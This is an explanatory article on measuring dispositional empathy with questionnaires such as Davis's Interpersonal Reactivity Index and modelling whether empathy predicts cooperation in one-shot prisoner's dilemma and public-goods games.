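# Measuring dispositional empathy and testing whether it predicts cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas

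## The question and the concepts it needs

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is better off if all cooperate. Psychologists and economists study these dilemmas with simple games played for money, the best known of which is the prisoner's dilemma. When two strangers play it once, each earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. In many experiments, about half of the players cooperate anyway.

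The people who cooperate may be those who feel for others more readily than most, a tendency that psychologists call dispositional empathy and measure with questionnaires. Researchers can test this by giving people a questionnaire, having them play the game, and seeing whether high scorers cooperate more. Whether the result is informative depends on what the game rewards, what playing it only once rules out, and which of several meanings "empathy" has.

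### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, and without talking, either to cooperate or to defect. Suppose the game pays in pounds:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 5, the other gets 5 | You get 1, the other gets 6 |
| You defect | You get 6, the other gets 1 | You get 2, the other gets 2 |

If the other player cooperates, you get £6 by defecting and £5 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get £2 by defecting and £1 by cooperating. Defecting pays £1 more whatever the other player does, so game theorists call it the dominant option. The other player faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. If you both defect, you get £2 each, when you could have had £5 each by cooperating.

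Researchers write my four possible payoffs as T (I defect, you cooperate), R (both cooperate), P (both defect) and S (I cooperate, you defect). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is above R, R above P, and P above S. Many researchers also require that twice R be more than T plus S, so that two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector (here £10 against £7). With these numbers, if I cooperate, I give up £1 and you gain £4.

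Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran almost exactly this game online, with payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 90 points instead of 6, 5, 2 and 1. Each participant made one decision in one game, and 61% of those assigned this version cooperated. Among the 1,609 participants across eight versions with different payoffs, cooperation rates ranged from 47% to 64%. University students, who each played all eight versions, cooperated less, with rates from 28% to 49%.

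Some people who cooperate have probably misunderstood the game, but misunderstanding cannot explain all cooperation. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 31 studies of online one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which all 7,322 participants had correctly answered four questions about which choice benefited which player. Women still gave away an average of 49.7% of their money, and men 45.2%. Giving cost them little, since the stakes were only 10 to 50 cents, but keeping the money was no harder.

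The public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version used in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players each have 20 units of money and decide how many to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each unit you contribute becomes 1.6 units, of which you get back 0.4. You lose 0.6 on every unit you contribute, whatever the others do, because you get your share of their contributions either way.

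If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 32. If the other three contribute everything and you keep your 20, you end with 44 and they end with 24. If nobody else contributes, you end with 20 by keeping your money and 8 by contributing it. Keeping everything pays 12 more in both cases, so contributing nothing is dominant, but four players who all contribute nothing end with 20 each instead of 32. Yet when Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, had groups of four make a single decision, in some groups with this same return of 0.4 per unit, people contributed an average of 40% to 50% of their money.

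### What playing once takes away

In most cooperation outside the laboratory, how you behave affects how people treat you later. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer loses the customer, so a selfish shopkeeper with some foresight will be honest even without empathy. In a one-shot game, the same people play together only once, anonymously, which removes these reasons to cooperate. You can't build a reputation because nobody will hear how you behaved, and the other player can't reward or punish you in a later round. You also haven't had earlier rounds in which to learn what to expect from other players.

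Small changes to a game can reintroduce those reasons. In the public-goods experiment just described, players saw what everyone had contributed and could then spend their own money to punish one another. A player who expects this has a selfish reason to contribute.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, measured how much a shared future affects cooperation. They had 40 players play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, in a rotation that prevented a player's choices from affecting how later partners treated them, even indirectly. Players cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten rounds and 22% in the last ten. Other players, after similar practice, played ten rounds with one partner and then ten with another, and cooperated 52% of the time with the first and 57% with the second. So a shared future more than doubled cooperation from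 the 22% seen without one. Only 5 of the 40 players who changed partners every round cooperated in more than half of their last ten rounds.

The fall from 38% to 22% is a reason to use the term "one-shot" carefully. Researchers often apply it to a series of games with a new partner each round, but a player in round 15 has already met fourteen people and may have lost money to most of them. In the strict sense, a one-shot game is a single decision with no feedback before it.

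Even in the strict version, players' expectations about each other seem to affect their choices. Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely the other person was to cooperate, and those who thought it likely were considerably more willing to cooperate themselves. A player who cared only about money would ignore this guess, since defection pays more whatever the other person does. Some cooperators may therefore be acting more on trust than on concern for the other person.

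### What "empathy" covers

If a friend calls to say she has lost her job, what you feel for her during the call is situational empathy, a response to one person on one occasion. Dispositional empathy is your general tendency to respond this way to different people over months and years.

A person's general tendency toward empathy is a poor guide to how much empathy they feel on a particular occasion. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* compared people's trait scores with what they reported feeling from moment to moment. Trait scores explained 7% of the variation in distress at another's emotion, while whether that emotion was pleasant or unpleasant explained 27%. An empathy questionnaire may therefore be a poor predictor of a single choice in a single game.

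Empathy also comes in different kinds, and the everyday word hides the differences. Davis (1980) separated several of them in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the questionnaire that most later studies use. Empathic concern is warm feeling for someone in need, such as being sorry for a friend and wanting things to go well for her. Daniel Batson, a leading psychologist on this subject, gives an example in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*. We can feel concern for an unconscious accident victim who feels nothing, so empathic concern does not require sharing the other person's feelings.

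Personal distress is a person's own anxiety at seeing someone else suffer. A second passer-by at the same accident may be so shaken by the blood that he hurries off without helping.

Perspective taking means adopting another person's point of view, as when you work out what a friend would like or hate to hear. It need not be kind, and Batson's essay for the National Humanities Center gives the example of a skilled chess player or negotiator who sees the position through the opponent's eyes in order to win. Well-meant perspective taking has two forms. Imagining how the other person feels tends to produce empathic concern. Imagining how you would feel in their place can also produce it, but you may become so absorbed in your own reaction that you stop paying attention to them.

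Some researchers use "empathy" in another sense, to mean catching someone else's emotion, as when her sadness makes you sad. A result about "empathy and cooperation" might concern any of these senses, and there is no reason to expect the chess player and the sympathetic friend to behave alike in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Batson's hypothesis

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is about empathic concern specifically. It holds that feeling empathic concern for a person in need produces altruistic motivation, which Batson defines as motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing that person's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* contrasts ultimate desires with instrumental ones, which people have only because they expect the thing desired to bring them something else. If I help you so that I can stop feeling bad, my desire to increase your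 welfare is instrumental, because my ultimate goal is my own comfort.

Almost everyone agrees that people who feel empathy help more, and a preregistered online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018 found this link again. Researchers disagree about why it exists. The three main egoistic explanations are that people help to stop the unpleasant feeling of empathy, to avoid blame and guilt, or to gain praise and a good opinion of themselves. All three predict that empathic people help, so a link between empathy and helping cannot distinguish them from Batson's explanation.

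Batson addressed this by changing the situation so that helping was no longer the easiest way to reach the selfish goal. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article for general readers, compares this to waiting until the grades are in to find out whether a student is interested in a subject or only in the grade. In one experiment, students watched another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. Students who felt little empathy for Elaine helped less when they could leave, but those who felt a lot of empathy still helped, which counts against the idea that they only wanted relief.

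A second experiment concerned Janet, a lonely student who wanted a friend. Participants who were asked to imagine her feelings offered her more time than others did, even when sealed envelopes ensured that nobody would know if they refused. Fear of disapproval does not explain this result very well.

These experiments are good, but they do not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person might help out of an ultimate desire to obey a norm, such as "help those in trouble", which is neither selfish nor altruistic in Batson's sense. Batson's experiments tested altruistic explanations against egoistic ones and left this third explanation largely untested.

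A one-shot prisoner's dilemma seems a good setting for continuing this argument. Because participants play once and in private, they can't expect repayment for cooperating or public blame for defecting. Defecting also earns more whatever the other player does, so the selfish choice always differs from the generous one. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, Batson and Ahmad (2001) told participants that the other person had already defected. Someone who wants only money then faces no dilemma, since defecting clearly earns more, but someone who feels empathy for the other person still has a reason to cooperate.

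One-shot cooperation does not rule out egoism, because a player may cooperate in complete privacy to avoid guilt or to feel decent afterwards, which economists call a warm glow. It refutes only the much weaker claim that people always maximise their own money. In addition, Batson's hypothesis concerns people in need, and an anonymous stranger facing the same payoffs as the player is not obviously in need of anything.

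### Three claims that people run together

The claim that empathic people cooperate more is about differences between people, and the evidence for it is a correlation between questionnaire scores and choices. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Zero means there is no straight-line relation, and a positive value means that people who score higher on one measure tend to score higher on the other. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.2 means they share 4% of their variation. Neither number is enough to conclude that one thing causes the other.

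People behave consistently enough in economic games that a trait could predict some of their behaviour. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, report correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 when people play the same game twice, and of about 0.40 between behaviour in one game and behaviour in another. But their own analysis of 770 studies, covering 51 personality traits and six economic games, suggests that a trait will predict this behaviour only modestly. The estimated correlations between traits and generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

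Empathy scores could correlate reliably with cooperation even if empathy had no effect on it. Women in Capraro's data cooperated slightly more than men. If women in some sample also rated themselves higher on empathy, scores and cooperation would correlate in that sample, whatever the reason for the women's choices.

The claim that making someone feel empathy raises cooperation is causal, so testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to the empathy treatment. Batson and Moran (1999), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, ran such an experiment with 60 women and found more cooperation among those they had led to feel empathy. The claim can be true even if questionnaire scores don't predict cooperation. For example, most people might feel empathy after reading a moving story about the other player, while nobody might feel it after seeing only a table of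 payoffs, including those with the highest scores.

The claim that empathy explains why people cooperate at all is much more ambitious. It implies that the 47% to 64% who cooperated without being told a moving story did so out of empathy. A correlation between empathy and cooperation gives this claim little support. Suppose, for example, that 55% of the more empathic half of a sample cooperate, and 45% of the less empathic half. The correlation between being in the more empathic half and cooperating is then 0.10, but the difference between the halves does not explain why 45% of the less empathic half cooperate.

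*Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma* (2017) shows how easily a correlation can be taken for an explanation. It examines whether game theory underpredicts cooperation because the theory neglects players' empathy, but its evidence is a correlation between players' empathy levels and their choices.

People may also cooperate for reasons other than empathy. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) found that people who cooperated more also gave more in a dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give another. This fits a general generosity, which may or may not involve empathy. In the same experiments, a sizeable group cooperated at 50% regardless of how much their cooperation benefited the other player. People concerned for the other player's welfare should cooperate more when it does more good, so this group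 seems more likely to have been following a rule of thumb about fair shares.

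## Working out what empathy should predict in each game

Anyone planning a study of empathy and cooperation needs to know how much empathy should matter in the game they have chosen. Games differ in how much concern for the other player is needed to make cooperating worthwhile, from a little to a great deal. In many games, the amount needed also depends on what the player expects the other to do. A simple model shows how much concern each game requires and whether expectations matter.

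### A weight on the other player's payoff

Suppose a player values an outcome at her own payoff plus λ (lambda) times the other player's payoff. If λ is 0, she cares only about her own money. If λ is 0.3, she will pay up to 30p for the other player to gain £1. If λ is 1, she cares about the other player's money as much as her own.

The idea goes back to Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which placed most people somewhere between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism, so that a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction" of their own. Edgeworth wrote this as one's own utility plus λ times the other person's, and called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. Edgeworth thought λ would shrink as the social distance between two people grew. An anonymous stranger in an experiment is very distant, so λ may be small in these games even for people who are devoted to their friends.

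The payoffs in this model have to be money or something else the experimenter can count. If they stood for everything the player cares about, they would already include her concern for the other player, and adding λ would count it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people pursuing any goals, including unselfish ones, can end up in the dilemma. For example, two people raising money for rival charities could face it. Empathy can only help with a dilemma if it gives the players a reason to want each other to do well.

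### Two thresholds

Suppose the player is sure that the other will cooperate. If she cooperates too, they both get R, which she values at R + λR. If she defects, she gets T and the other gets S, which she values at T + λS. Cooperating is at least as good for her if

λ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Now suppose she is sure that the other will defect. Cooperating gives her S and the other T, worth S + λT to her, and defecting gives them both P, worth P + λP. Cooperating is at least as good if

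λ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Each threshold is what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains from it. A player should cooperate if her λ is above both thresholds and defect if it is below both, whatever she expects the other player to do.

The common requirement that 2R > T + S is equivalent to requiring the threshold against a cooperator to be below 1. Without it, even a player who cared about the stranger as much as herself could prefer to defect against a cooperator.

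Some papers put the weight on a different scale. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) makes the two weights add up to 1, so a player who gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.2 gives her own 0.8, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.25. Its threshold against a cooperator is (T − R)/(T − S), which identifies the same people as the threshold for λ. Estimates on different scales need to be converted before they are compared.

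### When expectations decide

The payoffs in *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma*, a study of 47 people, are T = 0, R = −6, P = −72 and S = −120. They are easiest to think of as months in prison. If you both cooperate, you each serve six months, and if you both defect, you each serve six years. If only one of you defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves ten years.

Against a cooperator, defecting takes six months off your sentence and adds 114 to the other player's. The threshold is 6/114, or about 0.05, so very slight concern for the other player is enough to make you cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating adds 48 months to your sentence, bringing it to ten years, and takes 72 off the other player's. The threshold is then 48/72, or two thirds, and few people are likely to care that much about a stranger who defects against them.

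Most people's λ probably lies between 0.05 and 0.67, the range in which the choice depends on how likely they think the other player is to cooperate. For a player with a λ of 0.3, cooperating brings a net gain of 0.3 × 114 − 6 = 28.2 if the other player cooperates, and a net loss of 48 − 0.3 × 72 = 26.4 if the other player defects. She should cooperate if she thinks the probability that the other player will cooperate is at least 26.4/(28.2 + 26.4), or about 0.48. This threshold is about 0.88 for a player with a λ of 0.1 and 0.19 for one with a λ of 0.5.

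Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses the same model and gives the general rule. If q is the chance that the other cooperates, a player should cooperate when λ is at least

[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

This is again a price, the expected cost of cooperating divided by the expected benefit to the other player.

Trust makes cooperation easier in the prison game because a lone cooperator loses a lot (P − S is 48) and taking advantage of one gains little (T − R is 6). The effect reverses if T − R is larger than P − S, as Hashidate shows. Suppose the payoffs are T = 800, R = 500, P = 200 and S = 90. A player who cooperates gives up 300 points to give a cooperator 410 more, but only 110 points to give a defector 600 more. A player who cared only about the two payoffs would need a λ of 0.73 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only 0.18 to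 cooperate with a defector.

### When expectations drop out

Expectations make no difference in an intermediate type of game, where cooperating lowers your payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, whatever the other player does. In this game, T − R and P − S both equal c, and R − S and T − P both equal b, so both thresholds equal c/b.

In the game with payoffs of £6, £5, £2 and £1, cooperating costs a player £1 (c) and gives the other player £4 (b). A player should therefore cooperate if λ, the weight they put on the other player's payoff, is at least 0.25. Their guess about what the other player will do affects how much they expect to earn, but not whether they should cooperate.

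The table gives the λ a player needs in each of the three games.

| Expected chance that the other cooperates | Prison game (0, −6, −72, −120) | Pound game (6, 5, 2, 1) | High-temptation game (800, 500, 200, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1, and raised R from 3 to 4, 5 and 6. This lowered the threshold against a cooperator from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and left the threshold against a defector at 0.2. Cooperation rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. The model predicts this rise, but selfish players who sometimes make mistakes might show a similar trend, because they lose less by cooperating by mistake when R is close to T.

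### The public-goods game

To extend the model to a group, researchers usually add up the other members' payoffs, each with its own weight. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) does this for people connected in a network. The simplest version gives everyone else the same weight, λ.

Suppose there are n players, and each unit that anyone contributes returns m to every player. If you contribute one unit, you lose 1 − m, and each of the other n − 1 players gains m. Contributing is worthwhile if

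λ ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

With four players and a return of 0.4, you lose 0.6 for each unit you contribute and the other three gain 1.2 between them, so the threshold is 0.5. As in the pound game, what you expect the others to do doesn't affect the threshold, because you lose the same amount and they gain the same amount from your unit whatever they contribute.

A player therefore needs twice as much concern to contribute in the public-goods game with these common settings as to give in the pound game. Whether this threshold rises or falls as the group grows depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. With ten players and the same return of 0.4, it falls to 0.17, because a contribution helps nine other people. If the experimenter still multiplies the total by 1.6 but divides it among ten, each player's return falls to 0.16 and the threshold rises to 0.58.

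All this assumes that a player's concern for others adds up across people. If she instead cares about the others' average payoff, contributing one unit raises that average by only 0.4 and costs her 0.6, so she would need a λ of at least 1.5 to contribute. There is no obvious reason to prefer adding over averaging, and the choice can change the prediction for a player from contributing to free-riding.

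The model also predicts that people contribute everything or nothing, because each unit they contribute costs them the same amount and produces the same benefit. An average contribution of 40% to 50% could come from a mix of people who give everything and people who give nothing, but the model doesn't explain why anyone would contribute half.

### What a study should find

If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 in a sample, the 37.5% with the highest λ cooperate in the pound game and the rest defect, so an accurate measure of λ would predict choices very well. In the public-goods game with a threshold of 0.5, nobody contributes, so the same measure predicts nothing. In the prison game, 87% cooperate if everyone is sure the other player will cooperate, and none do if everyone expects defection.

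The sample and its empathy are the same in each case. A study may therefore find no correlation between empathy and cooperation because the game's threshold lies above or below almost every participant's level of empathy. A high rate of cooperation isn't evidence of an empathic sample, since the threshold may have been low.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. In another of Hashidate's examples, T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −2, and everyone's λ lies between one third and 1. The threshold is one third against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so each player should do whatever they expect the other to do. Two laboratories could therefore get opposite results from equally empathic people if the two groups had different expectations.

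In the pound game and the public-goods game, people with a higher λ should cooperate more, whatever they expect others to do. In the prison game, the effect of λ depends on those expectations. Concern should matter most among people with middling expectations and little among those who are sure the other player will cooperate, since almost all of them will cooperate too. Researchers using payoffs like these have to ask participants what they expect, or they will mistake differences in trust for differences in concern.

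Real choices are noisier than this. Baader and colleagues gave 106 online workers and 143 students eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and asked them how they would respond if the other person had already cooperated or already defected. In both groups, more than 70% changed their strategy at least once, so it makes little sense to call someone "a cooperator" without saying in which game. The changes mostly followed the payoffs, as the model predicts. People were more likely to cooperate only with cooperators when defecting gained them less or cost the other person more. Among the online workers, 48% did so in a game where the threshold against a cooperator was 0.22, and 27% in one where it was 0.94.

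### A questionnaire score is not λ

λ is an exchange rate between my money and yours. An empathy questionnaire asks people to describe their feelings and habits, and nothing in the answers says how many pence a person would give up for a stranger to gain a pound.

Social value orientation, the weight a person gives to another's payoff, is the measure closest to λ. Researchers measure it by having people choose between ways of dividing money or points. An empathy score will predict cooperation only if the trait produces some concern for this particular stranger and that concern raises λ enough to cross the threshold. If social value orientation predicted cooperation in a study and empathy scores did not, the likely explanation would be that empathy had not made people willing to give up some of their own payoff for the stranger.

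The model also assumes that players judge a gamble by its average outcome. A cautious player in the prison game may give extra weight to the possible ten years, and so need more concern for the other player, or more trust in them, to cooperate than the table shows. Hashidate considers players who doubt their estimate of how likely the other is to cooperate and, to be safe, act on a lower one. With a λ of 0.3, a player who put the chance of cooperation at 55% but acted as though it were 45% would defect.

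### Concern and belief

Empathy could affect cooperation by increasing how much a player cares about the other's payoff (λ) or by changing what she expects the other to do (q). *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma* takes both ideas from Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer's account of the "empathic brain", in which empathy gives people information about what others will do and motivates them to cooperate.

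Thielmann and colleagues include only one of these routes. In their theory, empathy matters because a game lets people act on concern for others, and they predict that more empathic people will behave more generously in all six games they study. They link expectations to other traits, such as a general willingness to trust.

That seems reasonable for empathic concern. It is less convincing for perspective taking, which could easily change what a player expects. For example, the player with a λ of 0.3 in the prison game might at first put the chance of cooperation at 60% and plan to cooperate. She then imagines the game from the other side, sees that the other player is just as tempted to defect and has just as much to fear, and lowers her estimate to 40%. Now she defects, although she cares about the other player as much as before. If she had imagined a decent person reasoning as she had,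 her estimate might have risen instead.

The model therefore makes no general prediction about perspective taking, which could raise or lower cooperation in the prison game and should have no effect in the pound game unless it also changes λ. This is a good reason to analyse the subscales of an empathy questionnaire separately. Comparing the two games would also help test how empathy works. If it works through concern, it should predict cooperation in both games, but if it works only through expectations, it should not predict cooperation in the pound game.

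### Other motives that lead to the same choice

People's choices sometimes contradict the model. In the high-temptation game, cooperating with a cooperator requires more concern for the other player (a λ of at least 0.73) than cooperating with a defector does (at least 0.18), so nobody who cared only about the two payoffs would cooperate only with cooperators. Yet this game was one of the eight that Baader and colleagues used, and 33% of the online workers and 28% of the students did so. The model predicts the opposite strategy, cooperating only with defectors, for any λ between 0.18 and 0.73, but that strategy made up just 5% of the online workers' strategies and 3% of the students' across all eight games.

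Fairness explains this better. A player who has no concern for the other's welfare but dislikes ending up with more than the other may cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting would put her ahead. She will never cooperate with a defector, because that would leave her both poorer and behind. Reciprocity leads to the same pattern. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, represent it as a weight on the opponent's payoff, like λ, except that the weight depends on how the opponent behaves. In a simultaneous one-shot game, a reciprocal player can respond only to what she expects the other to do, so her expectations could affect her choice even in the pound game.

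Baader and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which 97 students chose how to respond to a cooperator in 64 games. They estimated how much weight each student gave the other person's payoff, separately from random error, and found a significantly positive weight for 66% of the students. This is good evidence that most people are not simply selfish players making mistakes. It is weaker evidence that they care about the other person, because students in this role never earned less than the other person, so a dislike of being ahead would produce the same estimates.

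Guilt is even harder to separate from empathy. Thielmann and colleagues propose that guilt-prone people express guilt in the same situations where empathic people express empathy, and in the same way, by raising the other player's payoff. They say that separating such motives often requires comparing a person's choices across several games or asking people why they chose as they did.

The most useful comparison is with a game in which the player knows that the other has already defected, as in Batson and Ahmad's experiment. Fairness and reciprocity then both favour defecting, and most people feel little guilt about it. Concern for the other's payoff still favours cooperating if λ is at least (P − S)/(T − P). An experimenter who wants to detect the effect of concern should choose payoffs that make this threshold low, since in the prison game it is as high as two thirds.

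## Choosing and scoring an empathy questionnaire

Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI) gives four scores, and only one, empathic concern, measures the feeling Batson's hypothesis is about. Researchers often add the four together or combine them in pairs, which can hide a real link with cooperation or produce one with no clear meaning.

### The four subscales

Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, objected that earlier questionnaires combined in one score how readily people take another person's point of view and how strongly they react to another person's feelings. If such a score predicts helping, we can't tell which of the two is responsible. Davis gave more than 50 items to 452 students and looked for groups of items that people tended to answer alike. He then tried a revised set of 45 on another 427 students and kept the 28 that fitted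 their groups best, seven in each of four groups. The same four groups appeared among both men and women in a new sample of more than 1,100 students.

People rate each item from 0 (does not describe me well) to 4 (describes me very well), so each subscale score ranges from 0 to 28. For nine of the items, agreement indicates less of the trait, so the researcher has to reverse those ratings before adding them up.

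| Subscale | An ordinary item, paraphrased | A reversed item, paraphrased | Ordinary items | Reversed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | I often feel tenderness for people worse off than I am | Other people's bad luck seldom bothers me much | 2, 9, 20, 22 | 4, 14, 18 |
| Perspective taking | Before I criticise people, I imagine being in their position | Once I'm sure of my view, I don't listen long to other arguments | 8, 11, 21, 25, 28 | 3, 15 |
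| Personal distress | I fall apart when I see someone in urgent need of help | I usually cope well in an emergency | 6, 10, 17, 24, 27 | 13, 19 |
| Fantasy | I get caught up in the feelings of characters in novels | I seldom become absorbed in a book or film | 1, 5, 16, 23, 26 | 7, 12 |

The perspective-taking items are about how often people try to see another side, which is not the same as how well they do it.

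Davis published a second paper in 1983, on how the subscales relate to other measures. Konrath's *A critical analysis of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index* (2013) summarises its results from 1,344 students. Perspective taking correlated with an existing measure of cognitive empathy, and empathic concern with a measure of emotional empathy. People who scored high on either subscale tended to have higher self-esteem and get on better with others, while the opposite held for personal distress.

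### Scoring one person

Suppose a respondent called Maya gives these answers to the empathic concern items.

| Item | Maya's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Tender feelings for the less fortunate | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Sometimes not sorry for people with problems (reversed) | 1 | 3 |
| 9. Protective towards people being taken advantage of | 3 | 3 |
| 14. Not much disturbed by others' misfortunes (reversed) | 2 | 2 |
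| 18. Sometimes little pity for people treated unfairly (reversed) | 0 | 4 |
| 20. Often touched by things that happen | 2 | 2 |
| 22. Soft-hearted | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 20 |

The score on a reversed item is 4 minus the answer. Maya's score is 20, but a researcher who forgot to reverse the three items would give her 14. Without reversal, the most compassionate possible respondent scores 16 and the least compassionate scores 12, so the subscale barely distinguishes them. Someone who ticks 4 for every item, perhaps without reading them, gets the top score of 28.

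Many researchers number the answers from 1 to 5 and report an average instead of a sum. With this numbering, reversing an item means subtracting the answer from 6. Subtracting 1 from the average and multiplying by 7 converts it to a sum on Davis's scale. The average empathic concern of 3.80 that Konrath reports for 13,737 American college students is equivalent to 19.6, and the average of 3.99 for a nationally representative sample of American adults is equivalent to 20.9. Maya's score is therefore about average.

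### How reliable the scores are

Researchers usually check two kinds of reliability. Internal consistency is the extent to which people who agree with one item on a scale tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, and many want a value of at least .70. Retest reliability is the correlation between the scores the same people get on two occasions. Davis measured it by having 109 students complete the IRI twice, 60 to 75 days apart.

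| Subscale | Alpha (men, women) | Retest correlation (men, women) | Mean score (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | .72, .70 | .72, .70 | 19.0, 21.7 |
| Perspective taking | .75, .78 | .61, .62 | 16.8, 18.0 |
| Personal distress | .78, .78 | .68, .76 | 9.5, 12.3 |
| Fantasy | .78, .75 | .79, .81 | 15.7, 18.8 |

These figures are adequate for research on groups but not high, and empathic concern, the subscale that matters most for Batson's hypothesis, has the lowest alphas. For a seven-item subscale, an alpha of .70 means that any two items correlate at only about 0.25 on average. The total score is more reliable than any one item because the peculiarities of individual items partly cancel out.

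Alphas in later samples vary around Davis's figures. In *The Impact of Empathy and Coping Traits on Psychological Responses* (2026), a study of Japanese medical and nursing students, they ranged from .75 to .85 across two occasions. *Culture, Sex, and Group-Bias in Trait and State Empathy* (2021) reports alphas of .84 for empathic concern but only .64 for personal distress among Australian participants. Among Chinese participants, the alpha for perspective taking was only .61. Researchers should therefore report alphas from their own samples instead of relying on Davis's.

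Women scored higher than men on all four subscales in Davis's data, with the smallest gap on perspective taking. Since women also cooperated slightly more than men in Capraro's data, a study of empathy and cooperation should record each participant's sex.

### Other questionnaires

The main alternatives differ in what they count as empathy. The two oldest, which Davis wanted to improve on, are Robert Hogan's 1969 scale and Albert Mehrabian and Norman Epstein's 1972 scale. Hogan's scale combines items about understanding people with items about emotional reactions. Mehrabian and Epstein's was meant to measure only emotional empathy, but Davis pointed out that some of its items, such as one about seldom becoming involved in films, describe a cognitive response.

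Clinicians often use the Empathy Quotient, which Simon Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright designed for research on autism. Other common, more recent questionnaires are the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, and the Basic Empathy Scale.

| Questionnaire | What it counts as empathy | Items | Reliability | Drawback for a test of concern and cooperation |
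|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan | Mostly understanding others | 64 | Retest about .84 | One score for cognitive and emotional items |
| Mehrabian and Epstein | Emotional responsiveness | 33 | Split-half about .84 | One score, with some cognitive items |
| Empathy Quotient | Understanding, emotional reaction and social skill | 40, plus 20 fillers | Alpha .86 for the total, .36 for social skills | Socially skilled people score higher |
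| Toronto | Mainly emotional responsiveness | 16 | Alpha about .85 | One score, so concern has no scale of its own |
| Cognitive and Affective Empathy | Working out what others feel, and being affected by it | 31 | Alphas from about .65 to .85 for five subscales | No separate scale for concern |
| Basic Empathy Scale | Recognising and sharing emotions such as fear and sadness | 20 | Alphas about .79 (cognitive) and .85 (affective) | Measures sharing a feeling more than concern; developed with adolescents |

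The alphas for the Empathy Quotient come from *Assessing the French Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI)* (2025), in which Gaggero, Brunellière and colleagues gave both questionnaires to 339 French speakers. The Empathy Quotient's total score correlated with three IRI subscales, at 0.55 to 0.57 for empathic concern, 0.41 to 0.48 for perspective taking and about 0.2 for fantasy. It did not correlate significantly with the fourth, personal distress. The Empathy Quotient therefore overlaps a good deal with empathic concern, but any correlation with cooperation could also come from perspective taking or social skill.

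The IRI's empathic concern subscale is the best of these for testing Batson's hypothesis. Its reliability is modest, but it is the only one that measures concern by itself. The IRI is a poor choice for testing whether people who catch others' emotions cooperate more because, as Konrath notes, the concern items are about others' suffering, not about feeling what another person feels. The Basic Empathy Scale comes closer to measuring the latter.

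### Do the items form four scales?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the IRI's items fall into Davis's four groups. They test this with confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates how closely a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations between people's answers. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit and .90 is a usual minimum.

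Results for the four groups are mixed. Gaggero and colleagues gave participants all three French translations, two months apart, and found that each fit well, with CFIs of .94 to .95. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation on the Rationality of the Extant Ways of Scoring the Interpersonal Reactivity Index*, gave a 22-item Chinese version to 533 students and found a CFI of only .81. Besides using different versions, the two teams analyzed the five possible answers differently, which can affect the fit. Wang and colleagues treated them as points on a continuous scale, while Gaggero and colleagues treated them as ordered categories.

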